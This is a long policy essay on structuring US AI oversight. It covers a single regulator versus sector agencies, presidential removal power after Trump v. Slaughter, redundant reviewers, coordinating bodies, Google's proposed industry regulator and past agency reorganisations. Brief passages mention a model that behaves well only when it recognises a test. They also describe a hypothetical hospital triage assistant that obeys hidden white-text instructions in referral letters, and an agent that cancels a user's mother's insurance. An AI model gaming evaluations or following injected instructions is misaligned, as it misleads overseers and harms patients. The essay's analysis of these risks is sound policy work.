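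The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* draws a similar lesson from television. In its account, the FCC's rules held back broadcasting until cable appeared outside the commission's jurisdiction. But the FCC extended its rules to cable in the 1960s, partly to protect broadcasters, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so in 1968. Cable grew quickly only after the commission relaxed its rules. This history supports the worry about a powerful regulator better than the article's version does, because the FCC brought the alternative to broadcasting under its control too.

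The same article borrows the idea of "regime uncertainty" from the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that American investment stayed low in the late 1930s because business owners no longer trusted the rules to remain stable. Dividing oversight would not necessarily reduce this uncertainty, because a company that answers to eight agencies has eight sets of rules to watch. Mittelsteadt, who opposes heavy regulation, also thinks overlaps and contradictions discourage investment. Nabil gives the example of an AI investment adviser that handles personal data, which might come under the FTC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state regulators. He wants a way to settle such conflicts in advance.

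Defenders of division also hope that trying different rules will show which ones work. The Stimson Center makes this case for state regulation. Colorado has tried rules graded by risk, and New Hampshire has made deepfake fraud a crime. Comparing two states that regulate the same hiring software differently can give useful evidence, but sector regulators seldom allow this kind of comparison. If the FDA is strict and bank supervisors are lenient, a difference in accidents may only reflect how medicine differs from lending.

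The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends mostly avoiding new mandates for now, because waiting has an "option value": the government can still regulate later but cannot recover the costs of a premature rule. This is reasonable for a scheduling tool that the government can correct next year, but less so for models that anyone can download, since a harmful release may be just as irreversible as a costly rule. A single regulator could also write different rules for loans and scanners, or limit itself to the few dangers that are the same in every sector.

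### Political control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A president who controls the only AI regulator could use it to punish a developer that criticised the administration or to excuse one that supported it. Until recently, supporters of a single regulator usually answered that Congress could put the agency under a commission whose members served fixed terms and could be dismissed by the president only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had approved that arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress copied it for dozens of agencies.

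In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct, and Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on dismissing commissioners violated the Constitution. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the limit. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court regards as executive work.

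The ruling left a few exceptions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump immediately remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the central bank's unusual history and placed it among the bodies that do not exercise executive power. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of executive power.

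An AI agency has no comparable history to appeal to. If it could license models, write rules for companies and take them to court, the president could almost certainly remove its leaders at will, whether it had a commission or a single director. The Dartmouth plan's goal of insulating a Secretary of AI the way the Federal Reserve is insulated is now even less realistic. An advisory body with no power to give orders, such as Calo's robotics commission, might still qualify for protection, but the licensing agency needs that protection most.

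Congress can still make a takeover more difficult. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that it could require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a majority large enough to need minority-party votes. The Senate could also refuse to confirm a president's nominees. These measures can stop an agency from acting against a president's enemies, but he could still prevent it from acting against his friends by dismissing the minority members and leaving their seats empty. The research service also warns that such voting rules might prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all, a serious problem for an office that might have only days to stop a dangerous release.

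The ruling also weakens the case for division, because the president can now dismiss the heads of most sector regulators. Some, including the head of the FDA, never had protection from dismissal. Others may have lost it, and the dissent named the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among those at risk. But the Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks, kept its protection. Moving its work on AI in banking to a national AI regulator would give that work to officials whom the president can dismiss more easily.

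Dividing oversight still makes it somewhat harder for a president to get his way, since he may have to replace several agency heads, and any of them may resign in public. That did not stop the administration from pressuring Anthropic in 2026 through export controls and Pentagon purchasing, each of which required only one department.

State attorneys general and private lawsuits are harder for a president to control, because he cannot dismiss the attorneys general or the plaintiffs. But the White House framework would bar states from regulating AI development. For someone who mainly fears political control, federal preemption is therefore at least as worrying as a federal AI agency.

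The majority in *Slaughter* made a respectable argument against agency independence. The justices thought it mostly frees officials from the president, the one person whom voters can hold responsible, and often makes them more obedient to Congress. On that view, the president should control AI policy and take the blame when it fails, much as Gates wants a single point of accountability. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out in a separate opinion that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto if it wants to take back broad powers it gave an agency, since few presidents would agree to give them up. A Congress that is unsure about AI therefore has reason to grant only narrow powers at first.

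### When two reviewers are better than one

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in a 1969 essay, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, that governments should sometimes let agencies overlap, though reformers usually treat this as waste. He compared it to engineers putting backup parts into aircraft because every part can fail. If one reviewer misses 20 per cent of dangerous products, and a second, independent reviewer also misses 20 per cent, only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both.

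Duplicate agencies differ from spare parts in a machine because officials can notice that someone else is doing the same job. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies as choosing how hard to work, and each may make less effort because the other might do the job. If two reviewers relax and each independently misses 50 per cent of problems, together they will miss 25 per cent, which is more than one careful reviewer would have missed alone.

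| Arrangement | Each reviewer misses | All reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Two careful, independent reviewers | 20% | 4% |
| Two careful reviewers, the second missing 80% of what the first missed | 20% | 16% |
| Two independent reviewers who both relax | 50% | 25% |

Two independent reviewers can each be less careful than a single reviewer and still catch more unsafe products together. If the single reviewer misses 20 per cent of them, the pair does better as long as each misses less than about 45 per cent, the square root of 0.2. But two reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe products and either one can keep a product off the market, together they will block 19 per cent. A government that cannot hire enough AI specialists must also divide them between the two offices, so the choice may be between one good reviewer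 and two mediocre ones.

Independent checks are difficult to achieve with frontier models. Two agencies that receive the same test results from the developer, or use the same published benchmark, tend to miss the same dangers. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might pass both agencies' tests. The third row of the table is therefore a realistic picture of two agencies that copy each other's methods. They come closer to the second row if they design their tests separately and one has access the other lacks, such as to classified information about how foreign hackers work. CAISI and the NSA could complement each other in this way when they assess models' cyberattack capabilities.

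Agencies are most likely to make less effort when nobody can tell which of them failed. After the triage assistant's leak of patient files, for example, the health and privacy regulators can each assume that the other is investigating. Secret results make this worse because outsiders cannot compare the two agencies' work. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring each agency to report separately on the same models and publishing both reports after an accident. Ting's model also suggests that a second agency is most useful when the first may not share the government's aims. A captured regulator may not share them, so overlap is more valuable where the industry has a strong hold on one agency.

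Few defenders of division propose this kind of overlap. Under Engler's plan, only one agency could regulate each category of algorithm. Montgomery complains about existing overlaps, and Mittelsteadt wants his map to help Congress remove them. They favour dividing the work, which leaves each product with one reviewer. Landau's calculation supports adding a second reviewer, which a country could do with or without a single AI regulator.

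### Why oversight stays divided anyway

Governments also divide authority for reasons that have little to do with these arguments. In the US Congress, each committee oversees particular agencies, and its members gain publicity, influence and donations from doing so. They lose some of this if an agency's work moves elsewhere. The United States has separate regulators for shares and futures partly because the agriculture committees, which handled futures when most were for crops, have never wanted to give them up to the banking committees.

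AI bills show some of the same pattern. Senator Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would have the NSA, which that committee oversees, review frontier models. Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants a larger role for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Both choices can be defended on technical grounds, but legislators also know the agencies that testify before them and can change those agencies' powers without another committee's permission.

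Old statutes make the division of oversight hard to undo. A US meat inspection law of 1906 is one reason that the Agriculture Department inspects frozen pepperoni pizza while the FDA is responsible for frozen cheese pizza. Few people would design food safety that way now, but merging the two systems means rewriting laws that farmers, manufacturers and inspectors have relied on for generations. Creating a single AI regulator would raise the same problem across many more laws. The FTC alone administers some 80 statutes, and Congress would have to decide for each one whether to move oversight of AI to the new regulator.

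Agencies defend their territory too. In the spring of 2023, while senators were discussing a new AI regulator, the FTC hinted in blog posts that it might act on AI, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidance on AI in employment, as the R Street Institute noted at the time. An agency already working on a problem is harder to leave out of a reorganisation. But the poor response to the 2020 order suggests that agencies may fight to keep a responsibility and still neglect the unrewarding work that comes with it.

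Companies benefit from being able to choose their regulator. American banks can seek a national or a state charter, which helps determine who supervises them. An AI company has a similar choice, because it can usually avoid the FDA's rules for medical devices by selling its product as a general assistant. A company that has found a lenient regulator, or none, has good reason to oppose merging the agencies.

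Congress also finds it easier to do nothing, and when its members cannot agree, the agencies keep the powers they already have. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September that members disagreed about whether regulating AI was their job. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for immediate action.

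The current division of authority is therefore weak evidence that anyone compared the alternatives and found it best. The same interests would shape a bill to create a single regulator. The banking committees might insist on keeping authority over AI in lending, the armed services committees would probably keep military AI, and companies with lenient regulators would ask for exemptions. A regulator designed to cover every sector could open without authority over several of the most important ones.

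## Mixed arrangements: coordinating bodies and regulators for frontier models only

Two compromises would leave sector regulators in place: a coordinating body, which is roughly what Gates wants, and a regulator for frontier models alone. A country could adopt both.

### How agencies coordinate

American law offers many ways to make agencies with overlapping powers work together. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes the main ones, starting with consultation, whose effect depends on the wording of the statute. Under the federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before it registers a product, which it could probably do anyway. Before it issues pesticide regulations, it must ask the secretaries of agriculture and health for comments and publish a reply if they respond within 30 days. Under the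 stricter law on hydroelectric dams, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must accept other agencies' recommendations for a dam's licence unless it publishes findings that they conflict with the law. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal mining waste until the EPA agrees.

The coal rule gives the EPA a veto. Freeman and Rossi warn that if several agencies hold vetoes over one policy, an industry that captures any of them can disable it. Giving a second agency the power to block dangerous products makes the public safer, but letting it block safety rules may make the public less safe.

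Agencies also sign agreements to share information or divide work. In 1954 the FDA and the FTC agreed that normally only one of them would take action against a company over its prescription drug advertising. Courts seldom enforce these agreements, and an agency that dislikes one can stop cooperating. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009, after months of negotiation that included a White House office, the agencies signed another agreement, which named lead agencies, set deadlines and required a single set of records.

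Two agencies bind themselves more firmly when they write a rule together. In 2009 carmakers faced the prospect of three sets of standards: one from NHTSA for fuel economy, one from the EPA for greenhouse gases, and a third from California. NHTSA could let companies pay fines instead of complying, but the EPA could not. Staff from the two federal agencies pooled their data, often met daily, and in 2010 issued joint standards with a temporary alternative for small manufacturers. Freeman worked on several of the article's examples as an adviser in the Obama White House, so she was not a neutral observer, but the GAO also found that the two agencies had worked closely on the car rule. Joint rules are still rare, and made up 3.9 per cent of federal rules in 2010.

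A president can also have one office check other agencies' rules. Under a 1993 executive order, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget, reviews important draft rules and sends them to other agencies for comment. In 2025 President Trump extended the review to independent agencies, with an exception for monetary policy. The review comes late, when an agency may no longer be willing to change its rule, and it does little about an agency that never writes one.

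Control over money is a stronger power. By statute, the director of national intelligence can "develop and determine" a combined budget for intelligence programmes. Power over final decisions is rarer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settles disputes between executive agencies, but only on points of law and usually only when asked. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a council to help financial regulators resolve disputes over jurisdiction, but the council's recommendations on those disputes are not binding.

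### Sixty-six pairs or twelve links

In 2011 President Obama complained that 12 agencies dealt with exports. Twelve agencies form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), and the rules of any two may conflict. If each agency coordinates through a central office instead, 12 links are enough. A thirteenth agency would add 12 pairs but only one link. This is the simplest argument for a coordinating body for AI, since AI affects the work of at least as many agencies.

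Counting every pair of agencies exaggerates the advantage of a coordinating body, because most pairs have little to settle. If only ten of the 66 pairs have conflicting rules, the agencies can resolve them in ten conversations without a new office. Sending every dispute through a coordinating body can also cause delay. If each of the 12 agencies sends it one dispute a month and its staff can settle only eight a month, 48 disputes will be waiting after a year.

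Warnings also lose detail each time someone passes them on. If each retelling keeps 80 per cent of the useful detail, a health regulator's warning about the triage assistant reaches the bank supervisor with 80 per cent of its detail when the two talk directly, but only 64 per cent when a central office rewrites it first. The missing detail might be the white text in the referral letter.

Agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, so a coordinating body does better if it stays out of most contact between them. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several departments who had met over lunch for 25 years to compare problems. A coordinating body for AI could make agencies report incidents in a common format, let their engineers talk to one another, and focus on disputes the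 agencies cannot settle.

### What an office needs in order to direct

Any office can bring agencies together, but to settle their disputes it needs legal power, or enough influence that agencies act as if it had that power. The National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy, shows what an office can do with only some of that power or influence.

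| Condition | An office that can direct | The National Cyber Director |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Can give agencies binding instructions | Can advise, recommend and coordinate |
| Money | Sets or approves agencies' budgets | Reviews budget proposals and comments on them |
| Staff | Has enough experts to check what agencies report | Has about 85 employees |
| Access to the president | Has it regularly, even with unwelcome news | Depends on who holds the post |
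| Disputes | Decides them, or can force a decision | Has no power to decide them |

By design, U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* leaves the authority of every department head unchanged and gives the director no power over military or intelligence operations. According to Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, two cybersecurity experts warned at the outset that the director would have many responsibilities, few independent powers, and only as much influence as the president's confidence allowed.

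### The National Cyber Director's record

The office has been fairly good at writing plans. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the 2023 national strategy and its implementation plan fully met four of six criteria for such strategies. The plan fell short on measuring results and estimating costs. Staff told GAO that measuring results was not yet realistic. But the Treasury was already tracking the value of ransomware incidents, about $886 million in 2021, which offered one way to judge a campaign against ransomware.

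The coordinating office refused to estimate what its strategy would cost. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), it cited guidance from OMB, another White House office, that restricts what agencies can disclose about future budgets. GAO disagreed because managers need cost estimates to run programmes.

Its record on conflicting regulations is worse. The law makes the office responsible for coordinating efforts to streamline them. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, and 48 of them require companies to report incidents to the government. Eight financial regulators have 15 such regulations between them. An industry representative had earlier told the GAO that up to seven auditors might ask companies in one sector for the same information. The GAO calls the requirements only "potentially duplicative" because it compared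 their types and did not establish that companies were filing the same report twice.

Five years after Congress created the cyber director's office, the GAO found that efforts to align these rules had made limited progress. A forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024. The administration had also paused work under a 2024 presidential memorandum, including a plan to harmonise the rules, while it reviewed the memorandum. The GAO sent the office questions about its plans in September 2025 and had received no answers by June 2026.

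The office faced another test in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of new AI models alarmed officials. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drove much of the response. He had no special mandate to coordinate cyber policy, but he ran a large department and was prepared to press the issue. Frazier cites Politico reports that Bessent thought the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. Neither man received advance notice when Trump postponed the resulting executive order.

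A central office also depends heavily on having someone in charge. In *Launching and Implementing the National Cybersecurity Strategy*, GAO complained in 2023 that an acting official had been running the office since the first director resigned that February. Cairncross left in November 2026 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Jay Clayton took over temporarily (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). He already led the intelligence agencies and Trump's AI task force. Someone who holds three coordinating jobs has fewer people to persuade but much less time for each job.

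It is hard to tell how much of this record comes from weak powers and how much from the people involved. Cairncross had no technical background in cybersecurity, and some of the paused work belonged to other agencies. But a more expert director still could not have made 37 agencies rewrite their rules. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) puts stronger authority for the office first among its recommendations to Congress and the administration.

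Frazier suggests using the US trade representative as a model. Congress created that post in 1962 because it thought the State Department let foreign policy steer trade decisions, and by the end of the 1970s it had given the representative "primary responsibility" for trade policy. A similar law for AI would settle who leads, but it would be less useful for deciding how a bank supervisor should treat an AI loan assistant, because the supervisor would still have to follow its own statute. Congress could borrow from the law on dams and require agencies to follow the central body's recommendations unless they publish a legal reason not to.

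Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when Congress requires agencies to coordinate, it can become less clear who in the executive branch is responsible for the outcome. This could undermine the single point of accountability that Gates wants. The head of a body that needs a dozen agencies to agree can blame one of them for a failure. A duty to publish instructions and refusals would make it harder to shift blame this way.

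### Google's plan for an industry-backed regulator

Even a strong coordinating body can direct only the powers that agencies already have, and no US agency has a general power to make a developer fix a frontier model. A regulator for frontier models would fill that gap and leave hospitals and banks to their sector regulators. The EU has partly adopted this division with its AI Office.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, proposes a private "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. The plan would work roughly like this:

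1. A company joins once it has developed a frontier model. At first this could mean a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. NIST or the FARO would soon replace that number with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. The company publishes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, the safeguards for each level, its protection against theft and its plans for serious incidents.
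3. An independent auditor checks each year whether the company has followed its framework.
4. Before the company releases a substantially new model, it attests to the FARO that it has followed the framework and tested the model properly.
5. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, auditors could test the models themselves against them.

For AI below the frontier, Google would mostly rely on existing laws, with some additions such as rules for chatbots that children use.

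A private body has advantages, since it could pay market salaries and its staff could hold security clearances. Google's proposal also has precedents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets standards for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Google's example of the American Medical Association is weaker, because membership is voluntary and state boards license doctors.

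The power grid is the most instructive precedent. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary when a blackout in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people. Two years later, Congress passed a law to make them enforceable. Google is less clear about whether developers would have to comply. Its paper compares the FARO to private bodies that write and enforce binding rules, but its summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary". The early audits would also check only whether a developer had kept the promises in its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

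The risk of capture is high because the companies would fund their regulator and help govern it. They could also correct problems before an auditor finished its report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a published weakness could help attackers. But confidentiality leaves the federal overseer as the main outside check, and it can use its veto sensibly only if its staff can tell when the FARO is wrong. The Commerce Department would find that difficult on CAISI's present budget. Under Google's plan, the government would need to hire fewer experts, but some would still have to be very good.

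### A public licensing body

Like Google's plan, the Brookings proposal to license frontier models relies on independent auditors. After a bad audit, a public licensing body could keep the model off the market, but a FARO could do so only if Congress gave it that power. American courts are also wary of private regulators unless a public agency has the final say.

But a public body would have trouble matching the industry's salaries, and the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders. A private board would be somewhat better protected, but the president would still control the department that oversees it. Congress could combine the two plans. A well-paid private body would develop the tests and run the audits, where its expertise is most useful, and a government agency whose officials answer to elected politicians would decide whether to allow releases.

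Both plans depend on which models count as frontier models. Google concedes that computing power is a poor measure of risk. Testing for dangerous capabilities is better but misses other faults. The model beneath the triage assistant, for example, obeys instructions hidden in documents, which makes it easy to trick but not good at attacking other people's computers. If the model fell below the threshold, the frontier regulator would have no authority over its developer, and the health regulator would be no better off than it is now.

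### Cases on the boundary

Suppose a large developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and a start-up with ten employees trains it further on biology papers until it can help design a virus. The further training uses a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. If the threshold also counted the original training, the start-up would fall under the frontier regulator, but so would every student who adapts the same model to write poetry. A capability test would separate the start-up from the students, but only if somebody tested the modified model before it spread.

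It would be more practical to regulate the original release. The regulator could require the developer to attempt such modifications itself, with a realistic budget, and to withhold the model if they produce a dangerous one. This would miss techniques that nobody has invented yet, so the start-up should also have to report if it deliberately adds capabilities in a listed field such as virology. A vendor that adapts the model for a hospital would have no such duty and would deal with the health regulator.

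AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with software tools, are a different problem because they move between sectors. If a man asks an agent to manage his elderly mother's affairs, it might order a cheaper version of her medicine, move money from her savings to pay for a year's supply, and cancel her health insurance as no longer necessary. The pharmacy would receive a valid order, the bank an authorised payment and the insurer a proper cancellation. The mother would be left without health insurance even though each company may have followed its own regulator's rules.

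A frontier regulator might find nothing wrong with the model, which could pass every test for weapons or cyberattacks. Somebody has to look at the agent's whole sequence of actions. The 2009 agreement on power lines could serve as a precedent for deciding who, because it settled in advance that the Interior and Agriculture departments would lead on projects on federal land and FERC would lead on the others. The FTC could lead by default on consumer cases involving agents, with a right to obtain the agent's records from the company that runs it and a duty to share them with the other regulators. Congress would also have to require bank supervisors to cooperate.

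The hardest case is a product whose fault lies partly in the model. Suppose the health regulator hides instructions in 100 referral letters. The developer's original model follows five of them, and the vendor's version, after further training, follows 40. The vendor has made things worse, but restoring the original model would still let five patients jump the queue. The regulator can order the vendor to fix or withdraw the assistant without first calculating each company's share of the blame, and leave compensation to the courts.

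Whether five in 100 is acceptable depends on the use. It might be tolerable in a program that summarises newspaper articles and unacceptable in an emergency department, so a frontier regulator cannot set the right figure without the health regulator. The rule for dams would suit this relationship. The frontier regulator would have to follow the health regulator's recommendation for repairing the model, or publish its reasons for refusing within a fixed time. It would sometimes have good reason to refuse, because hospitals may want a model that ignores every instruction it finds in a document, while an office using the same model to process emailed requests needs it to follow some of them.

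## What past mergers and splits of regulators show

Governments have merged and split regulators in other fields, and some of the resulting agencies are now decades old. The results are hard to judge because governments usually reorganise after a disaster and change the rules, budgets and leaders at the same time.

| Year | Change | Problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | The US split its Atomic Energy Commission | One body promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety |
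| 2002 | The US merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security | Many agencies shared the job of preventing terrorist attacks |
| 2010 | The US created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Seven agencies protected borrowers, usually as a side task |
| 2012 | Japan moved nuclear safety out of its industry ministry | The ministry also promoted nuclear power |
| 2013 | Britain split its Financial Services Authority | A single regulator had missed the dangers building up in banks |

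### Twenty-two agencies in one department

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, customs inspectors worked for the Treasury, immigration inspectors for the Justice Department and the Coast Guard for the Transportation Department. Congress moved all of them into the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. Congress left out the FBI and the CIA, although their failure to share what they knew about the hijackers was one of the main complaints after the attacks.

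The GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk federal programmes in January 2003. DHS's *GAO High-Risk Management* acknowledges that earlier GAO research had found large organisations can take years to complete transformations less difficult than this one. In September 2021 the department still met only three of the five criteria for leaving the list, according to the GAO. Two years later the GAO narrowed the listing to the department's information technology and financial management.

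The trouble with financial management began with an attempt to centralise it. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026) describes two failed efforts to build one accounting system for the whole department, from 2004 to 2006 and from 2007 to 2011. In 2014 the department began letting its component agencies modernise their own systems, and the Coast Guard's was fully working by August 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) expects to spend $853 million on its system, and the immigration enforcement agency has not yet estimated the cost of its own.

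The department tracked savings of $502 million in 2023 from coordinating its purchases of common goods and services, according to *Department of Homeland Security* (Currie, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress. It has found it harder to agree on definitions. The GAO asked it in July 2021 to adopt a common definition of "targeted violence", and officials were still reviewing a draft in February 2025. Putting officials in the same department evidently does not guarantee that they will agree on a definition, although supporters of a single AI regulator expect it to settle on one for AI.

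When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it merged agencies without merging the committees that oversaw them. The Heritage Foundation's *Stopping the Chaos* reported that the number of committees and subcommittees overseeing the department grew from 86 to 108 in its first seven years. The Atlantic Council (2020) later counted more than 90. The 9/11 Commission had asked Congress for a single point of oversight. *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, 2019) describes this as the one exception among the commission's recommendations, which the government had otherwise mostly addressed.

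In the House alone, seven committees have authority over the Department of Homeland Security's customs and border agency, according to Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security*. The much larger Defense Department answers mainly to the armed services committees. A head of AI policy who had to satisfy the committees for banking, health, commerce and defence would nominally be the single point of accountability, but could receive contradictory instructions from them.

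### Disaster response after the merger

FEMA was an independent agency before it joined DHS. Its director then reported to the secretary of a department created mainly to stop terrorism, and the department moved some of FEMA's disaster-preparedness work to other offices. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Federal help arrived late, and congressional investigators blamed officials at every level of government. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *About the Committee* cites an investigation that found more than $1 billion in waste, fraud and abuse in FEMA's response to Katrina and Hurricane Rita, which followed a month later.

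The Coast Guard had moved into the same department and performed very well, rescuing more than 33,000 people after Katrina, so the merger may not fully explain FEMA's problems. The law that created DHS required the department to keep the Coast Guard intact, with its commandant reporting directly to the secretary, while FEMA had weaker protection. The agencies' work also differs. The Coast Guard rescues people every day with its own boats and helicopters, while FEMA depends heavily on states and other federal agencies.

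Congress reached a similar conclusion in 2006. It left FEMA in the department but returned most of its preparedness work, limited the secretary's power to take away its functions, and let FEMA's head advise the president directly during disasters. The GAO nevertheless added federal disaster assistance to its high-risk list in February 2025. Currie reports that recovery programmes are still divided among more than 30 federal entities, with different requirements and timetables. The United States also had 27 disasters that cost at least $1 billion in 2024, up from 14 in 2018, so FEMA might have struggled under any arrangement.

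If Congress moved the FDA's reviewers of AI devices into a national AI regulator, the Coast Guard's experience suggests keeping them together, with their existing powers and direct access to the regulator's head. FEMA's experience shows that a unit can suffer when its work is not the new organisation's main purpose.

### One agency for borrowers

In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban abusive mortgage lending. The Fed issued broad rules in July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Six other federal agencies had a part in protecting borrowers, but most focused mainly on other work, such as keeping banks solvent.

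The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over most of this work. Congress gave it the power to write rules under 18 older laws and to examine large banks for compliance with them. The bureau could also examine mortgage companies and payday lenders, which no federal agency had routinely inspected. The consolidation was incomplete from the start, because banks with assets of $10 billion or less kept their old examiners and most car dealers won an exemption.

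The new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quickly solved a problem that divided agencies had left unsolved for years. American home buyers used to receive two overlapping sets of forms, one designed by the Federal Reserve and the other by the housing department. In 1996 Congress told the two agencies to simplify and combine the forms, but they did not manage it. The CFPB published a combined version in 2013, and lenders began using it two years later. The bureau had sole authority over the forms as well as a clear order from Congress to combine them.

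By its own count, the CFPB, an agency of fewer than 2,000 people, had obtained about $21 billion for consumers by early 2025 in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. That total does not measure what the seven older agencies would have achieved over the same years, or how much the bureau's rules cost lenders or harmed the borrowers they then turned away.

The bureau has since become an example of the risk of giving one body most of the power. After President Trump returned to office, his administration tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of its staff, but a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals in March 2025. A revised plan would have cut about two-thirds of the staff. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let that plan go ahead immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau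 and its union to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee to lead the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), said at a hearing that he had an "open mind" about how many workers the bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). In September the Senate Banking Committee sent his nomination to the full Senate on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

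Congress had tried to protect the bureau from this kind of pressure by giving its director a five-year term and funding it through the Federal Reserve, so that it would not need money from Congress each year. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, and in 2025 Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The courts have so far preserved the staff, but Reuters reports that the administration also ordered all employees to move to Washington, which was likely to make many resign.

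When an agency with sole authority stops working, others may lack the legal power to replace it. The Federal Reserve can't take back on its own the rules it gave up in 2010. State attorneys general can still enforce much of the law that created the CFPB, and the FTC can still sue many lenders that are not banks, but neither can send examiners into a large bank. Congress could give a second agency the same powers as a future AI regulator, to use if the regulator missed its deadlines. That would help only if the second agency kept enough experts to do the work and the president didn't weaken both agencies.

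Cutting seven agencies at once would have been harder than cutting the CFPB, but before 2008 those seven did too little to protect consumers even without cuts. The CFPB's record therefore supports the argument for an agency with one mission about as much as it supports the fear of relying on a single agency.

### Separating nuclear safety from nuclear promotion

From 1954, US law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of playing down doubts about the emergency cooling of reactors, and a federal court had ruled that it was not taking environmental law seriously. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving research and promotion to a new energy agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

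Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. Most of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, and their habits were slow to change.

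The accident also shows that a single regulator can fail to warn about a fault shared by many products. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer and an inspector at the regulator saw the danger, but nobody gave the operators in Pennsylvania a clear warning, even though the regulator had authority over both plants. After 1979 the regulator set up an office to analyse incidents across the industry, and the power companies created their own institute to share lessons. A single AI regulator would need a similar office to connect a hospital's report about hidden instructions with a bank's.

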